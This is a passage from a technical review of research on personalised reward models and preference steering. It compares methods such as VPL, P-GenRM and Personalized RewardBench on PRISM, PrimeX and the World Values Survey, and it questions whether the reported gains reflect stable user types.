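Shuffling the vectors controls for the ways steering can improve accuracy that are unrelated to the individual. Any steering vector might make a chatbot stop hedging and answer like a survey respondent. Somebody else's vector would bring the same benefit, so a difference between the first and last columns must come from the match between the vector and the person. When Eldagla and colleagues made the same comparison with people's reward directions, a simulated user's own direction beat another user's by 40 percentage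 points, but the difference was about zero on PRISM and Community Alignment.

The shuffled comparison exaggerates the benefit of personalisation, though, because using another person's vector can be less accurate than treating everyone alike. Suppose 80% of people belong to one type and 20% to another, the types give opposite answers, and everyone gives their type's answer 90% of the time. A model that knows each person's type is right 90% of the time. One that gives everyone the majority's answer is right 74% of the time, and one that uses a random other person's type is right 64%. Personalisation therefore improves accuracy by 16 points over treating everyone alike, while the shuffled comparison shows a gain of 26 points. On PrimeX the corresponding gains are 2.4 and 5.3 points.

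Users' vectors could beat shuffled ones even if they captured nothing finer than group membership. For example, a vector that recorded only whether someone was British or American would still predict their choices better than a random person's vector. Shuffling vectors only among people of the same country, age and religion would be a stricter test.

The steered model is also not a good predictor in absolute terms. It got 64.9% of answers right on the World Values Survey, while always guessing the most common answer would get about 73%. Steering lost much of the personal information. When Xu and colleagues predicted answers directly from the latent vectors, without the language model, they got 78.9% right with a person's own vector and 72.7% with no personal information.

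On PrimeX, personalised steering raised accuracy by 11.2 points where a person disagreed with the majority but lowered it by 3.7 points where the person agreed. The researchers measured this after shrinking each PrimeX vector towards the mean by an amount they had chosen on separate data.

By picking the most informative question each time, VISTA achieved 94% of the available gain on the World Values Survey after about eight of 131 questions. On PrimeX, it achieved 62.5% of the gain after asking a quarter of the available questions. Choosing informative questions is easier in surveys than in chat because everyone answers the same questions, so the developer can learn in advance which ones distinguish people.

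When Xu and colleagues plotted the survey's respondents along the two main directions in which their answers varied, they saw a smooth gradient with no clusters. Clusters could still exist in other dimensions, but the gains on this survey evidently don't depend on people falling into separate groups.

### Groups of similar users

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) do use groups in *P-GenRM*. Their reward model is a language model that reads some of a person's past choices, describes what the person seems to want in the current situation, turns that description into a weighted list of criteria, and scores the responses. They convert the descriptions into lists of numbers and sort them with K-means into 50 clusters, called *user prototypes*. To judge a response, the system can average several scores based on the person's own history with scores based on similar people from the same prototype.

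The table shows accuracy on versions of PRISM and Chatbot Arena that other researchers filtered for hard, personal choices. All the models are based on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reward model | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry model for everyone | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| P-GenRM, one score from the person's own history | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| 32 scores from the person's own history | 67.7% | 75.6% |
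| 16 from the person's own history, 8 from similar users | 68.1% | 75.9% |
| 8 from similar users only | 57.7% | 66.9% |

The prototypes only slightly improved accuracy. Adding scores from similar users was no more accurate than adding more scores from the person's own history, given standard errors of about 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.7 on Chatbot Arena, but using similar users took fewer scores in total. With 16 scores from the person's own history, increasing the number of scores from similar users from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy on PRISM from 68.1% to 64.6%. Using only scores from similar users was less accurate than using a reward model with no information about the user.

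That result suggests that the person's own history matters, which Eldagla and colleagues did not find on PRISM. The filtering may explain part of the difference. P-GenRM can also take the topic into account, whereas a fixed set of weights can't represent someone who wants brevity in one setting and detail in another. But a person's history may include earlier turns of the same conversation, and these could show what the person is trying to do rather than what kind of person they are.

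Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose 50 prototypes because further clusters added little information and took more computing time, and accuracy levelled off beyond 50. They also clustered descriptions of a person in a particular situation, so the same person can belong to several prototypes. The 50 prototypes are therefore not evidence of 50 types of users.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from pairs of responses that should differ mainly in how well they suit the person who asked. It uses 2,830 real questions, each from a different person, along with that person's earlier questions and a list of points the person wanted covered. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered those points and another that avoided them.

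Gemini 3 Flash itself, with no information about the person, had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.9%. Much of what looks like personal preference was therefore predictable from the question alone. Some of it reflected ordinary differences in quality, since human judges rated the preferred responses between 4.9 and 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6.

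Giving reward models the raw record of a person's earlier questions made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to convert the record into a list of the person's likely requirements. With that list, the reward models recovered their accuracy and often did better than they had without any personal information. Among methods designed for personalisation, VPL scored between 58% and 67%, and PAL, which describes each user as a blend of prototypes, scored about 50%.

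These scores are weak evidence of how well VPL or PAL finds types. The benchmark has one question per person, so the researchers had to adapt both methods, and nobody can check whether a preference inferred from one of a person's choices predicts their next choice. The preferred response was also written to fit the person's requirements, not picked by the person.

Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark shows which reward models will train better chatbots. Its ranking of six reward models correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the chatbots trained on them, compared with 0.14 or less for the filtered PRISM and Chatbot Arena data. With only six models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

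### Does the disagreement come from stable types?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement between annotators reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. In the samples they examined, the most common cause of disagreement was the amount of detail, but they found several others, and a disagreement could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
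|---|---|---|
| The prompt allowed more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One response complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |

A person's taste in responses does not necessarily reflect a stable type. One example is the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", to which one response described the database software and the other began to imitate its command line. Two people who disagree about these responses have read the request differently. There seems to be little reason to expect them to disagree about the next ambiguous prompt too, so a model that assigned them to types would probably learn nothing useful. A clarifying question would serve both people better.

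Disagreements about refusals are better candidates, because someone who thinks a chatbot should not discuss one dangerous subject may well think the same about similar subjects. Preferences about technical difficulty lie somewhere in between, because they depend on both the person and the topic. A programmer may want an advanced answer about code but a simple one about quantum mechanics.

In Community Alignment, the longer response won only 50.8% of held-out pairs, which could mean that nobody cares about length or that two equal groups with opposite preferences cancel out. If those preferences were strong and lasting, Eldagla and colleagues' personal weights should have captured them, provided that the language model's description of a response records its length. A more direct check would be to split each annotator's choices into two halves and see whether the people who favour shorter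 responses in one half also do so in the other.

The survey of 15,000 people that accompanied Community Alignment shows how hard it is to see types in a distribution of tastes. Each person saw 20 prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four responses to each. In every country, scores on the two value dimensions formed a single peak near the balanced position, though many people scored some way from it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues interpret this spread as diversity of values.

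Some of that spread must be noise. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on each dimension rests on about seven choices. People with no lasting values, who picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses, would then have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same noise could hide real groups, since it would blur two equal-sized groups with true averages of 0.4 and 0.6 into a single peak.

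### Why simulated users show larger gains

The table shows how much accuracy improved when a method used a person's own information instead of treating everyone alike.

| Test | Users | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eldagla and colleagues, planted preferences | Simulated | 39 |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | Real | 0 |
| Xu and colleagues, Food2D | Simulated | 11.0 |
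| Xu and colleagues, PrimeX | Real | 2.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, World Values Survey | Real | 1.6 |
| Bai and colleagues, images, 31 to 60 pairs | Real | 7.8 |

As in the UltraFeedback tests of VPL, one reason for the difference is that simulated users disagree about more of the test. In both simulations, a model that treats everyone alike is right only about half the time. When Xu and colleagues counted only the World Values Survey questions that closely divided respondents, the gain from steering rose from 1.6 to 3.6 points.

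Simulated users also follow fixed rules that the model can represent. Eldagla and colleagues built theirs from weighted sums of the same numbers the reward model uses, and left out pairs where a user was nearly indifferent. In a simulation by Bai and colleagues, users always picked the image with the higher score, and the fitted weights predicted about 90% of their choices, compared with about 77% of real people's choices.

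Finally, real people contradict themselves, and nobody knows how often. Food2D's simulated users choose so noisily that even a model that knew their exact tastes would be right only 66% of the time, so 61.4% is a good result there. The equivalent limit for PRISM and Community Alignment is unknown, so 67% could be close to the best possible or far below it. Asking the same people some questions twice would help estimate that limit. If people gave the same answer both times in 70% of cases, and their repeated answers were independent, no model could predict more than about 82% of their choices. PRISM's procedure doesn't repeat questions, and the overlap in Community Alignment comes from different people judging the same prompt.
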